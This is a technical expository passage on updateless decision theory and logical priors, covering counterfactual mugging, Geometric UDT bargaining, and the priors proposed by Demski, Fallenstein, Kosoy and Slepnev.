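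Eventual Learning lets the prior lag behind the agent's current beliefs. Suppose *f*(*t*) is *t*/10, rounded down, with time in weeks. Omega makes its offer every week on the same digit, and the agent works out in week 10 that the digit is even. The prior it acts on does not include this result until week 100, so it pays for 99 weeks, or $9,900 in all, and then stops. If Omega uses a new digit each week, and the agent computes each one only when Omega asks, the delayed prior never includes that week's digit. The agent then keeps paying, and its prior eventually contains plenty of evidence that Omega keeps its promises. Policy selection uses a similar delay, measured in stages of the inductor.

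Learning-UDT is harder to satisfy because it includes the case *n* = 0. Apart from some early decisions, the agent has to follow UDT under its original prior and also do what is best under every later set of beliefs. This is impossible in the endless mugging, where paying every week for ever is best under *P*₀ but refusing every week for ever is best under the beliefs that include the digit. The prior must therefore give little or no weight to scenarios in which one possible world affects another without end. Demski does not know whether a prior can meet this condition and still be rich enough to learn from. He also does not insist on Eventual Learning as a principle of rationality, and uses it mainly to show how badly UDT can fail to learn.

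### The threat of self-modification

Demski has an imaginary critic raise the main objection, which is that any agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself. In week 1, the agent above can foresee that it will stop paying in week 100. Stopping is a mistake according to its week-1 prior, so it should remove the rule that makes it learn. The critic also rejects restricting the prior, because an agent whose prior rules out endless muggings is deluded unless reality rules them out too.

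Demski first replies that nobody had proved that UDT itself avoids self-modification. That was true in 2024, but the reply is weaker now because Demski and colleagues sketched results of this kind for several versions of UDT in 2025. He also argues that an agent with a broad prior would rewrite itself anyway, because if people can see that UDT has trouble learning, so can a rational agent. This argument works only if the agent can doubt its prior. An agent that judges everything by its prior would consider the lizards a good reason to refuse, so it would see no problem to fix.

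Demski therefore argues that people are in just that position. Suppose the designers of an AI want it to use the human prior and have narrowed this down to two candidates. They can't tell which is right, but the AI will be able to. One candidate is so bad that acting on a 50:50 mixture of the two would be a catastrophe by the standards of the other. The designers would want the AI to find out which is right and drop the wrong one. Demski says people are also still working out which prior they endorse, so they should not lock in their current one. He also suspects that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many connections between worlds at a time, which might restrict the prior without any delusion.

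Slepnev objected that ordinary UDT can already learn in such cases without needing to change its prior. Suppose that one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. An updateless agent with enough time chooses the policy of running the computation and opening the right envelope, and if it has no time, it opens neither. Demski answered by looking for cases where acting on the evidence is not the best policy under the prior.

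### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) contains such a case. An AI's designers think humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and the AI will find out which within seconds of being switched on. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Each hypothesis about human values might concern only the world where it is true, or it might concern both worlds equally. If the puppy hypothesis concerns both, then humans who value puppies want puppies even in the world where humans value rainbows. Demski calls hypotheses that concern both worlds *nosy neighbors*.

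| Policy | Value if hypotheses concern only their own world | Value if they are nosy neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans do not value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, UDT learns what humans value and acts on it, but in the right-hand column it makes rainbows whatever it learns, because rainbows take fewer resources. Nosy neighbors are hard to exclude, since one world can contain facts about another. For example, someone in one world might simulate the other in detail, and mathematics alone contains a description of both.

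Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. He first tried this on the repeated mugging. Suppose Omega will visit five times about the same coin toss and the agent has $500. A standard bargaining rule, due to the mathematician John Nash, maximizes the product of the parties' gains. Here the parties are the two sides of the coin, and each gets nothing without an agreement.

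| Times the agent pays | Final wealth if Omega pays out | Final wealth if Omega collects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Paying all five times maximizes expected utility, but the product is highest when the agent pays twice. Demski admitted that the example is loose. The side that loses money gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to bargain unless the deal is part of a larger one.

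Geometric UDT makes the idea precise. Divide the prior into hypotheses *H*ᵢ, and let π_b be the policy an updating agent would follow. This is the default if the hypotheses fail to agree. The agent then chooses

$$\pi^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi} \; \prod_i \left( \mathbb{E}[u \mid H_i, \pi] - \mathbb{E}[u \mid H_i, \pi_b] \right).$$

Each factor is what one hypothesis gains over the default, so no agreement may leave a hypothesis worse off. A reader noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule must explicitly exclude policies that make both hypotheses worse off. With nosy neighbors, the default is worth 100 to the rainbow hypothesis and 90 to the puppy hypothesis. Any extra rainbows would mean fewer puppies, so there is nothing to trade, and the AI can make what humans value. Trade becomes possible if one world is better suited to making rainbows and the other to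 making puppies. Suppose the rainbow world could hold 10 rainbows or 100 puppies, and the puppy world 100 rainbows or 10 puppies. The default gives each hypothesis 10 of what it values and a swap gives it 100, so the AI swaps, much as Dai's paperclip and staple agents would have agreed to do.

Slepnev replied that if both hypotheses give both worlds equal weight, making only rainbows is the right answer and there is no point in finding out which world is real. Demski answered that the 50:50 odds describe ignorance about what humans truly value, and that Geometric UDT does better by those true values, whatever they are. That is true compared with an updating agent but not compared with UDT, because if humans value rainbows, making rainbows in both worlds is worth 200 to them and the default only 100. Geometric UDT gives up some expected value to avoid the catastrophe of making only rainbows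 when humans wanted puppies.

The rule also breaks down when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences. Any change that is better under one is worse under the other, so at least one factor is zero or negative, and the rule can no longer distinguish the default from a change that is better under all the other hypotheses. Demski expects broad sets of hypotheses to contain many such pairs. He suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" chosen so that it almost certainly includes the true human values.

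The default also makes no deal with the original lizards, who reward updating. An updating policy already gives them what they want, and paying Omega would forfeit the reward under the Lizard World hypothesis, so the agent refuses to pay. Lizards with other odd demands would have to offer something in exchange.

For a digit of pi, whether the agent pays depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If a single hypothesis covers the mugging and gives each parity a probability of 1/2, paying gains $4,950 over the default, so the agent pays. If "odd" and "even" are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under "odd" and loses $100 under "even", so the agent refuses. Demski's suggestion to weight each hypothesis by its probability makes the rule less sensitive to such divisions in general, but it does not help here, because the "even" hypothesis still loses from the deal.

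## Can the prior be written down? Worlds that no short proof rules out

An agent has to start with a logical prior, whether it then keeps it, updates it or bargains over it. So far "the digit is even" has had a probability of 1/2 because that seems right for a digit nobody has computed. But a working prior has to cover every statement the agent's plans might depend on, including statements about its own program, and the agent needs a definite way to compute it.

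### Theories drawn at random

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the practice of giving probabilities directly to logical sentences back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Gaifman in 1964. Much of the later work on logical priors starts from a construction that Demski proposed in *Logical Prior Probability* in 2012. It builds a theory one random sentence at a time:

1. A program writes a random sentence, choosing each piece of grammar with a fixed probability, so short sentences come up more often than long ones.
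2. If the sentence contradicts those already kept, the process discards it. Otherwise it keeps the sentence.
3. The process repeats these steps for ever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. Whichever of "A" and "not A" enters the theory first excludes the other. If no other sentence affected A, and the program wrote "A" twice as often as "not A", then A would have probability 2/3.

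Demski proved that these probabilities are coherent. A theorem can't contradict a consistent theory, so the process keeps it when it eventually comes up, which gives it probability 1. The process also eventually keeps anything that follows from the sentences already kept. In the long run every random theory settles each sentence as true or false, so each theory is one of the consistent worlds in Gaifman's mixture.

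No program can always tell whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones, so Demski also showed how to approximate the probabilities. To estimate the probability of A, the program draws sentences as before, but spends only a limited time *t* looking for a contradiction after each one. If it finds one, it drops the latest sentence and continues. The run ends when the theory contains "A" or "not A". The program then starts a new run with a larger *t*, and tracks the fraction of runs that end with "A". Any contradiction can be found by a finite search, so runs that miss one become rarer as *t* grows, and the fraction approaches the true probability.

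*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) credits Demski with first formally stating a further requirement, that every consistent theory a program can list should have a nonzero probability. A later version of the prior draws random programs instead of random sentences. It treats everything a program prints as a list of claims and adds the whole list if it is consistent with the theory so far, so one draw can add infinitely many sentences. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains that this lets an agent learn to trust a machine with more computing power than its own, because verifying some of the machine's outputs makes the agent more confident in the rest.

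### Why every such world has the same digits

If the random process in Demski's prior starts with the axioms of Peano arithmetic, every world has the correct digits of pi, as with any coherent assignment. If the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰ is even, paying Omega is worth −$100, so the agent refuses without having computed anything.

PA also settles which policy the agent's program follows, so the agent can't compare that policy with any other. Leaving out PA's axioms would allow theories in which the digit is odd, but each of them breaks a rule of arithmetic that the calculation relies on, so assuming PA rules them out.

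An agent could use one of Demski's approximations instead of the finished prior. At a small enough *t*, the program hasn't found the proof about the digit, so some of its theories still include "odd". Demski considered this an advantage of the prior. The approximation treats a statement whose proof is too long to find like one with no proof, so the statement's probability depends on how well it fits the evidence.

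But the proof of convergence doesn't constrain the probabilities at any particular stage. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a method could give a digit any probability until it found a proof, then jump to 0 or 1, and still converge to a coherent distribution. They propose a stricter standard, *inductive coherence*. Take a program that, on each input *n*, outputs 0, outputs 1 or never stops. An inductively coherent method eventually gives "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" probabilities that sum to at most about 1, without first running the program on that input. More generally, its probabilities come to respect any pattern of sentences provably excluding or implying one another, as long as a fast program can identify the pattern. They proved that an approximation to the version with random programs meets this standard.

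The standard governs how the probabilities of related statements fit together. For a long series of digits, the probabilities of "even" and "odd" must eventually sum to about 1. An agent facing Omega needs the probability that a particular uncomputed digit is even, but the definition doesn't require that probability to be near 1/2 rather than 0.9.

### What a prior can learn from examples

Priors over consistent theories also have a problem with statements that PA does not settle. An agent that has checked a million even numbers, and found that each is the sum of two primes, ought to become more confident that all of them are. It would be natural to want its confidence to approach certainty as the examples accumulate. Demski's prior doesn't have this property because, unless the axioms prove the general statement, "there is a counterexample" is consistent with any number of favourable examples.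 The random process can therefore still draw it, with a probability that never falls below some minimum above zero.

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, studied priors that do learn in this way. They use a condition due to Gaifman:

$$P(\text{for every } n,\ A(n)) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P(A(0) \text{ and } A(1) \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A(n)).$$

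Hutter and colleagues wanted a prior to satisfy Gaifman's condition, which says that if every instance of a general statement has probability 1, the statement must have probability 1 too. They also wanted the prior to rule nothing out in advance, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The strongest form of this second condition gives every satisfiable sentence a nonzero probability, and it conflicts with Gaifman's. "PA is consistent" amounts to saying that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. PA proves this of each number separately, so Gaifman's condition gives the general statement probability 1 and its negation probability 0, even though PA can't refute the negation. Hutter and colleagues therefore weakened the second condition and proved that some priors satisfy both.

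Nobody can compute those priors, even approximately. If a machine can check A, PA proves every case of a true statement "for every *n*, A(*n*)". Gaifman's condition turns certainty about the cases into certainty about the general statement, which in turn settles the cases of more complicated general statements. Repeating this step makes a prior that is certain of PA certain of every truth about the whole numbers, and no program can converge on all of those truths.

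Demski hoped to keep some of the benefit by requiring the prior to give probability 1 only to every true Π₁ sentence. A Π₁ sentence is a claim that every number passes a test a machine can carry out, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A Π₂ sentence is a claim that for every number there exists another that meets some checkable condition, such as "for every *n* there is a pair of primes larger than *n* that differ by 2". A prior that met Demski's requirement would give probability 1 to the consistency of its own axioms, which PA can't prove.

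At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Demski found that a coherent prior that a program can approximate must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences if it converges to certainty on true Π₁ sentences (MIRI, *New report*, 2014).

If a Π₂ sentence is false, it has a counterexample *n*, and the statement that no number does what the sentence requires for *n* is a true Π₁ sentence. The prior assigns that statement probability 1, so it assigns the false Π₂ sentence probability 0. Now suppose that every true Π₂ sentence had a probability of at least 1%. A program could compute successive approximations to a sentence's probability and output "true" whenever the current one was above 0.5%, and "false" otherwise. Its output might change many times, but for every Π₂ sentence it would eventually settle on the right answer.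 Logicians have long known that no program can do this. So some true Π₂ sentences must have a probability below 1%, and the same argument works for any other positive threshold.

A designer who wants a coherent limit must therefore give up either certainty about true Π₁ sentences or a reasonable minimum probability for true Π₂ ones. Demski found the second kind of failure worrying, because the point of using probabilities for mathematics is to avoid being badly wrong about sentences that can't be proved. Any of these priors gets the digit of pi right in the limit, but UDT's difficulty is with what the agent believes before then.

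### Worlds with undiscovered contradictions

In 2012 Benja Fallenstein proposed a prior that deliberately includes impossible worlds. It keeps any world that contradicts none of the theorems on a fixed list. Fallenstein was trying to describe an AI that rewrites itself, and needed an agent that could weigh the possibilities it couldn't rule out by proof. Fallenstein got the idea from Gaifman's 2004 paper, in which a limited reasoner considers only finitely many sentences and has to respect only those deductions that use no other sentences.

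The model starts from a finite set *S*, which contains every sentence of PA shorter than 3↑↑↑3 symbols. That number is a tower of exponents (3 to the power 3 to the power 3, and so on) with more than seven trillion 3s, but its exact size does not matter.

A *world* is any subset *X* of *S*. The sentences in *X* are true in that world, and the other sentences in *S* are false. A very long sentence, *s*_X, describes the world. It uses "and" to join every sentence in *X* with the negation of every other sentence in *S*. Most worlds are absurd. For example, a world may contain both a sentence and its negation.

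To remove the worst of them, list the theorems of PA in a fixed order and stop after *N* of them, where Fallenstein takes *N* to be 4↑↑↑↑4, a number that dwarfs the first. If the negation of *s*_X is on the list, the model discards *X*. The set of worlds that remain is

$$W = \{\, X \subseteq S : \text{“not } s_X\text{” is not among the first } N \text{ theorems of PA} \,\}.$$

Fallenstein gave every world in *W* the same weight, "for lack of a better idea". The probability of a sentence is then the fraction of surviving worlds in which it is true:

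$$P(x) = \frac{\text{number of worlds in } W \text{ that contain } x}{\text{number of worlds in } W}.$$

Tossing a fair coin for every sentence in *S* and then updating once on the list of theorems gives the same result. The agent does a fixed amount of mathematics at the start and does not revise the prior when it later proves more.

A short program can carry out the whole construction, and it always finishes, though no physical computer could run it. The construction was meant to give people a definite object they could prove things about.

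### How the agent chooses

The agent also receives a description of its decision problem. This consists of the possible observations, the actions available after each, and a list of world programs *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Each program returns the agent's utility, and comes with a finite list of the values it might return. On receiving an observation, the agent takes five steps:

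1. It lists every policy.
2. It checks the probability of "my program follows this policy" for each policy in turn. If it finds one with probability zero, it does what that policy prescribes and stops.
3. It computes the expected utility of every policy π:

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_i p_i \sum_u u \cdot P(U_i \text{ returns } u \mid \text{my program follows } \pi).$$

4. It selects the policy with the highest expected utility, and breaks ties alphabetically.
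5. It returns the action that this policy prescribes for its observation.

Fallenstein calls the second step playing chicken with the universe. The agent would take any action that the prior ruled out, but the prior never rules one out. This is because *W* contains the world that lists exactly the true sentences in *S*. PA proves only truths, so it never refutes that world.

Now suppose some policy had probability zero. The agent would follow the first such policy on every observation, because the second step doesn't depend on the observation. The sentence "My program follows this policy" would then be true, so the true world would contain it. But every world in *W* has positive weight, so the sentence would have positive probability. This contradicts the supposition, so no policy has probability zero, and the rule never applies.

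The threat still matters, because it ensures that every conditional probability in the third step has a definite value. The argument works for any prior that gives the true world some weight, not just one with uniform weights.

PA can prove which policy the agent follows, since the program always finishes. But that proof has to trace the agent's enormous calculation, and it comes after the first *N* theorems. The model therefore keeps worlds in which the agent follows each of its other policies. These worlds are logically impossible, but the agent needs them to compare its options.

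In the five-and-ten problem, there is a very short proof that if the agent takes the $10, the world program returns 10. Every surviving world in which the agent takes the $10 has that outcome, so the agent values the bill correctly. A spurious theorem, "if I take the $10, I get $0", can't come early enough in the list to do harm, because together with the genuine one it would rule out every world in which the agent takes the $10. That would give the action probability zero, which would make the agent take it.

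Fallenstein's set-up also requires a proof, much shorter than the bound, that if the agent returns an allowed action, each world program finishes and returns one of its listed values. The condition on the agent is needed because world programs may run copies of the agent, and would never finish if the agent didn't. With such a proof, each world program returns exactly one listed value in every surviving world, so the probabilities of its outcomes sum to 1, as the expected utility calculation requires.

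### The odds depend on which sentences the set contains

The uniform prior has an obvious weakness, and a very small set of sentences is enough to show it. Let *S* contain only *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*". There are eight ways to make these true or false, and elementary logic rules out the four that get the third sentence wrong:

| *p* | *q* | "*p* and *q*" |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
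| false | true | false |
| false | false | false |

*p* is true in two of the four worlds, so its probability is 1/2. Now add a sentence *s*, and suppose that "*s* implies *p*" is one of the listed theorems. Where *p* is true, *s* can be true or false, so those two worlds become four. Where *p* is false, *s* must be false too, so those two worlds remain two. *p* is then true in four of six worlds, and its probability rises to 2/3, although nobody has learned anything in favour of *p*. If the theorem were "*p* implies *s*" instead, the probability would fall to 1/3.

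The same effect can occur with digits of pi. Suppose the set contains "the digit is even" and the five sentences "the digit is 0", "the digit is 2" and so on to 8, and the theorems include the obvious links between them. Six worlds remain, one for each even digit and one in which the digit is odd, so "even" has a probability of 5/6. If the set also includes the five sentences for the odd digits, ten worlds remain and the probability returns to 1/2.

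This can change what the agent does. If we start with "the digit is even" alone and add sentences that each imply it but are otherwise unconnected, each addition doubles the number of worlds in which the digit is even, while the number in which it is odd stays at one. After six additions, "even" has probability 64/65, and paying Omega is worth about $55. After seven, the probability is 128/129, and paying loses about $22. Fallenstein's *S* includes every sentence up to a certain length, so it also contains sentences that make "even" less probable, but nothing guarantees that the effects cancel.

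One reader, looking for a bias of this kind, suggested giving more weight to worlds in which long sentences that join many claims with "or" are true, because such sentences are easy to make true. Fallenstein agreed that the uniform prior might well be systematically biased, and regarded it as a stand-in for a better prior over the same worlds.

It does pass one test that Demski's prior fails. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) reports on another MIRI workshop, where the participants adapted Demski's prior to a reasoner who considers only finitely many sentences. They wanted statistical information to carry over to single cases. If the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated statements are true, it should assign a probability of about 0.9 to each statement it knows nothing else about.

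Paul Christiano noticed that under Demski's prior they don't. The random process tends to draw the shortest statements first, and in effect tosses a fair coin for each. After about a fifth of the statements, it reaches the limit on false ones, so the rest must be true. The first statement on the list therefore has a probability of about 1/2, as does any statement whose number has a short description, however large the number. Hahn comments that the prior assigns an oddly high probability to short statements being exceptions to broad trends.

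Given that exactly 90% of the statements are true, equal weights make every world that fits this description equally likely, so each statement has a probability of 0.9 (provided *S* contains only these statements and combinations of them). But equal weights also prevent the agent from learning about unproved statements from similar ones it has checked. If it verifies the first thousand statements and finds 900 of them true, the next one still has a probability of 1/2, because the prior treats the statements as independent.

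### The missing number for the digit

Fallenstein said that the uniform prior would be the wrong choice for counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi, and that it would be better to keep the definition of impossible worlds and treat the prior over them as a black box that "satisfies the obvious assumption" about high digits of pi, presumably that each parity has a probability of 1/2. If that holds whichever policy the agent follows, paying has its usual expected value of $4,950, and the agent pays. It pays even if it could prove the digit's parity with further work, because its prior takes account of only the first *N* theorems. The model therefore shows that an agent can keep a fixed logical prior without contradiction, but it assumes the probability of 1/2.

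*N* also determines which digits count as high. Computing the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰ would take an impractically long time, but the proof is still tiny compared with 4↑↑↑↑4, so the parity of that digit is among the listed theorems. If the digit is even, it is even in all the surviving worlds, and the agent refuses to pay. The agent bargains only over digits so remote that the proofs of their parity are too long for the list. Choosing *N* therefore raises the same problem as choosing when to stop the inductor in policy selection.

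Another reader thought the model left out the hard part, because it doesn't explain how an agent should manage the conflict between the probabilities it has after searching short proofs and the certainties that long proofs would give it. Fallenstein replied that this was a different problem, and that the aim was to work out what maximising expected utility over logical possibilities could mean. Before this, Fallenstein could discuss Nesov's version of the mugging only in words or with a model built for that one case, and could not define a general agent precisely enough to prove how it would behave.

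That seems a fair defence of the definition of worlds. But for the model to supply probabilities, either the set of sentences and the list of theorems must both have non-arbitrary sizes, or those sizes must not affect the probabilities.

### What happens as the bounds grow

If *S* stays fixed and the list of theorems gets longer, the probabilities do eventually stop changing, because there are only finitely many worlds and PA refutes each refutable one after finitely many theorems. But the limit is useless to the agent, because by then PA has proved what the agent does, and all its policies except one have probability zero.

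Fallenstein didn't know whether the settled probabilities would themselves approach a limit if *S* then grew as well. The question concerns statements that PA neither proves nor refutes, such as "PA is consistent", since the probabilities of all the others end up at 0 or 1.

One reader tried to define the limit directly by drawing a random sentence *y* that is consistent with PA, favouring short ones, and defining the probability of *x* as the chance that *x* is consistent with PA and *y* together. This gives theorems probability 1 and refutable sentences probability 0. However, if PA and *y* together neither prove nor refute *x*, both *x* and its negation are consistent with them, so the probabilities of *x* and its negation can sum to more than 1.

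No one knew how much the probabilities depend on the way PA's sentences are written, either. Fallenstein expected ugly results if the bounds were fixed and the notation was strange enough. Fallenstein hoped for something like the standard theorem that changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program that prints a given text by at most a constant, but described this as a guess.

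Another suggestion was that the prior could start from a much weaker theory than PA, perhaps one weak enough to assert its own consistency, and learn the structure of PA by observing the results of computations. The uniform prior would be seriously handicapped here, because it doesn't learn from samples.

### One bound in place of two

Two years later Vanessa Kosoy independently arrived at nearly the same model, and her *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* credits it to Fallenstein. Kosoy's version has a single bound *D*, the "depth of analysis". It tosses a fair coin for every sentence to decide whether the sentence is true, and tosses all the coins again until the result contains no contradiction at most *D* symbols long. The probability of a sentence is its chance of being true at the end. Any sentence longer than *D* stays at 1/2, because no contradiction that short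 can involve it. Each provable sentence reaches probability 1 once *D* is large enough.

To handle actions it does not take, Fallenstein's agent threatens to take any action that the prior rules out. Kosoy instead values each action at the greatest depth at which "the agent takes this action" still has a positive probability, just before a contradiction rules it out. In simple cases this gives the right values, because the consequences of an action have short proofs and the agent's choice has only a long one. One commenter feared that stopping there might create new problems. Because the depth can differ between actions, the agent can end up using cruder probabilities to judge one action than another.

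Expected utility also needs care. The obvious method is to multiply each possible value of the utility by its probability and add up the results. But a statement that the utility equals some number with a very long expansion is itself longer than *D*, so it has a probability of 1/2, and the sum over all such numbers is infinite. Kosoy takes utilities between 0 and 1 and works through their binary digits:

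$$E_D(U) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k}\, P_D(\text{the } k\text{th binary digit of } U \text{ is } 1).$$

If the first digit is certainly 1, the second has probability 1/2 of being 1, and the rest are certainly 0, the expected utility is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. In general, the terms shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite, even though every digit far enough out has probability 1/2 of being 1.

Kosoy used the model to define a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is the utility one should expect if its program were running in a particular machine, averaged over hypotheses about the universe. Finding the program with the highest score answers the question of what to install in one's robot. Leaving aside the computation required, Kosoy expected that program to do well in counterfactual mugging. Kosoy described the measure as "partially updated" because it relies on a rough model of the universe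 from the start.

In the discussion, Kosoy guessed that the probability of a general statement would approach 1 if PA proved all its instances. Demski answered with Sawin's result that some true Π₂ sentences would then end up with probability 0, if the probabilities converged at all. He doubted that they would converge.

His argument concerns a sentence X that currently has a probability of 1/2. Choose a sentence Y that hasn't yet appeared in any contradiction. Suppose the next contradiction to come to light consists of "Y", "if Y then X" and "not X". A quarter of the worlds in which X is false contain both of the other sentences, so those worlds go, and the probability of X rises to

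0.5 / (0.5 + 0.375) ≈ 0.57.

There is always another unused Y, so the probability can receive a push of the same size however far the process has gone.

Kosoy replied that if X is a symbol with no axioms about it, the worlds where X is true mirror those where it is false at every depth, at least approximately, so the probability of X should stay near 1/2. Each contradiction that counts against "not X" has a matching one that counts against X. Whether the probability settles depends on how soon the matching contradiction appears, and neither of them had a proof.

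## Can the prior be written down? Averaging over inconsistent theories

Fallenstein's prior assigns weights to worlds, and the agent has to assume that those weights don't favour either parity of a remote digit. At a MIRI workshop in September 2013, Slepnev and Paul Christiano tried assigning weights to theories instead. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, Slepnev suggests that a logical prior might be a probability distribution over inconsistent theories whose contradictions an AI's creators have not yet found. If the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰ is even, one such theory is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰ is odd". The participants needed three attempts to turn this into a working definition.

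### Two attempts that failed

The first attempt adapted a method that Fallenstein and Christiano had devised for consistent theories. Like Demski's prior, the method builds a random theory one sentence at a time, but it goes through every sentence in turn. If the axioms so far don't settle a sentence, the method randomly adds either the sentence or its negation. Every consistent theory with finitely many axioms has a nonzero probability of arising this way, but a theory that contains both PA and a false statement about a digit can never arise.

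To let such theories in, the participants checked each new axiom only for short contradictions, and found that the process can get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most ten steps, and adding either A or "not A" produces a contradiction in eight. The process can then add neither sentence. The theory must already have been inconsistent, since one of the two has to be true, but proving this takes both eight-step arguments, which is too long for the check to find. A full consistency check would have caught the problem earlier. Fallenstein's model can't get stuck this way because it starts with complete worlds and discards the bad ones.

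The participants considered going back to adjust the earlier probabilities whenever the process got stuck. They dropped the idea because they couldn't guarantee that a statement's probability would settle rather than oscillate forever.

The second attempt scored each theory by its chance of passing a randomly chosen test that any consistent theory would pass. A theory here assigns true or false to every sentence, possibly in contradictory ways. Its chance of passing is called its *quality*, so a consistent theory has quality 1. A statement has the quality of the best theory that includes it. If the best theory in which the digit is odd passes with probability 0.97, then "the digit is odd" has quality 0.97.

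Omega also needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were different. The participants tried defining "A counterfactually implies B" to mean that "A and B" has the same quality as A, so adding B doesn't make the best theory any worse. But PA stays consistent whether we add the axiom "PA is consistent" or its negation. Both extensions have quality 1, so under this definition PA counterfactually implies both that it is consistent and that it is not. The same happens with any statement that the assumption leaves open, because adding either the statement or its negation leaves the quality unchanged.

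### Probabilities from the lengths of proofs

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so an agent learns nothing from the fact that the theory proves a particular one. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* illustrates this with P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P = NP were true, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail, and this conditional would still seem right after someone proved that P and NP differ. But anything follows from a falsehood, so in formal terms no consequence of P = NP would be more valid than any other.

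The third attempt uses proof length to distinguish genuine consequences of an action from spurious ones. A direct proof of what an action would earn follows the world program from the action to the payment. Slepnev expected a spurious proof to be longer because it first simulates the agent to show that the agent doesn't take the action.

Proof length alone can't serve as a probability, because in a complicated problem every relevant proof is long. Suppose each extra symbol halves a proof's weight, and that the shortest proofs of three possible outcomes have 1,000, 1,003 and 1,010 symbols. The largest weight is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Dividing each weight by the sum of the three gives usable probabilities of about 0.888, 0.111 and 0.001.

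Slepnev found a sampling procedure that produces such fractions. A program writes random proofs in PA, with short ones more likely, and discards the invalid ones. Some of the remaining proofs show that "if my program does *a*, the world program returns *u*". The probability of *u* given *a* is the fraction of these proofs about *a* that end in *u*. For each action, including those the agent doesn't take, the fractions sum to 1. For the action it does take, PA proves only one outcome, which therefore has probability 1. Slepnev compared this to how people lose confidence in an unproved statement when the obvious ways to prove it fail.

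The procedure only needs to check that each proof follows from the theory's axioms, not that the theory is consistent. It therefore works just as well in PA plus a false axiom about a digit.

*Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, a LessWrong post from 2014, restates the idea for a single sentence *s*. It encodes proofs as strings of bits, so that each extra bit halves the chance of a random string being that proof:

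$$P(s) = \frac{\Pr(\text{a random string is a proof of } s)}{\Pr(\text{a random string is a proof of } s \text{ or of not-}s)}.$$

The post compares this to a courtroom where both sides may present arguments. In PA plus "the digit is odd", the new axiom is a one-line proof that the digit is odd. If that proof is 20 bits long and the shortest refutation, which has to compute the digit, is a million bits long, then the probability of "odd" is only about 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁹⁸⁰ below 1. The theory is inconsistent, but an agent that samples proofs from it will almost never find the contradiction.

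These numbers don't generally behave like ordinary probabilities. If a theory's contradiction is so short that every sentence is about as easy to prove as to refute, then every sentence has a value near 1/2, and the values of three mutually exclusive outcomes sum to about 1.5. *Counterfactual Induction* describes a similar case with four events, exactly one of which must happen. Proof lengths might give a value of about 1/2 to each statement of the form "one of these three events happens." The values of the four such statements would then sum to about 2, but under any probability distribution they would sum to 3, because each event appears in three of the statements. Slepnev's fractions avoid the first problem because the procedure divides by the total for all the outcomes of an action. But they give the agent only the probabilities of outcomes given its options, not a probability for every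 sentence.

### Choosing a program

The resulting decision procedure, UDT 1.5, uses a list of theories *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. The agent's options are programs it could run. Let *m*ᵢ(*B*, *u*) be the probability that a random valid proof in *T*ᵢ proves "if the agent runs *B*, the world program returns *u*". The probability of *u* given *B* is then

$$P(u \mid B) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i(B,u)}{\sum_i w_i \sum_v m_i(B,v)},$$

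where *v* runs over all the values that the world program might return. The agent looks for the program with the highest expected utility, runs it on whatever it has observed, and returns the result. It can estimate the probabilities to any precision from finitely many samples, though it may need an enormous number. If the only relevant proof takes 200 bits, a random string matches it about once in 10⁶⁰ tries.

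Slepnev took the idea of choosing a program from Dai, who had proposed it in 2011 on a private mailing list under the name UDT2 and later reposted it in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Dai was considering a prisoner's dilemma between two UDT agents, one of which has to move within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation while the other has vastly more time. While working out the consequences of its options, the agent with more time is likely to simulate the other and prove what it will do. It then defects, because defecting gives it a better outcome once the other player's move is settled.

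Dai thought that the faster agent should rewrite itself into a program K, which simulates both original agents and cooperates if and only if both turn into K within a time limit. Even if the slower agent then proves that its opponent has become K, it can also prove that K will defect unless the slower agent becomes K in time, so its best option is to become K.

In UDT2, unlike in UDT, the agent chooses which program to become and takes into account how long it spends choosing. Dai suggested interrupting the agent's mathematical reasoning at regular intervals to ask which program it would be best to become at that moment. One option is to keep thinking until the next interruption.

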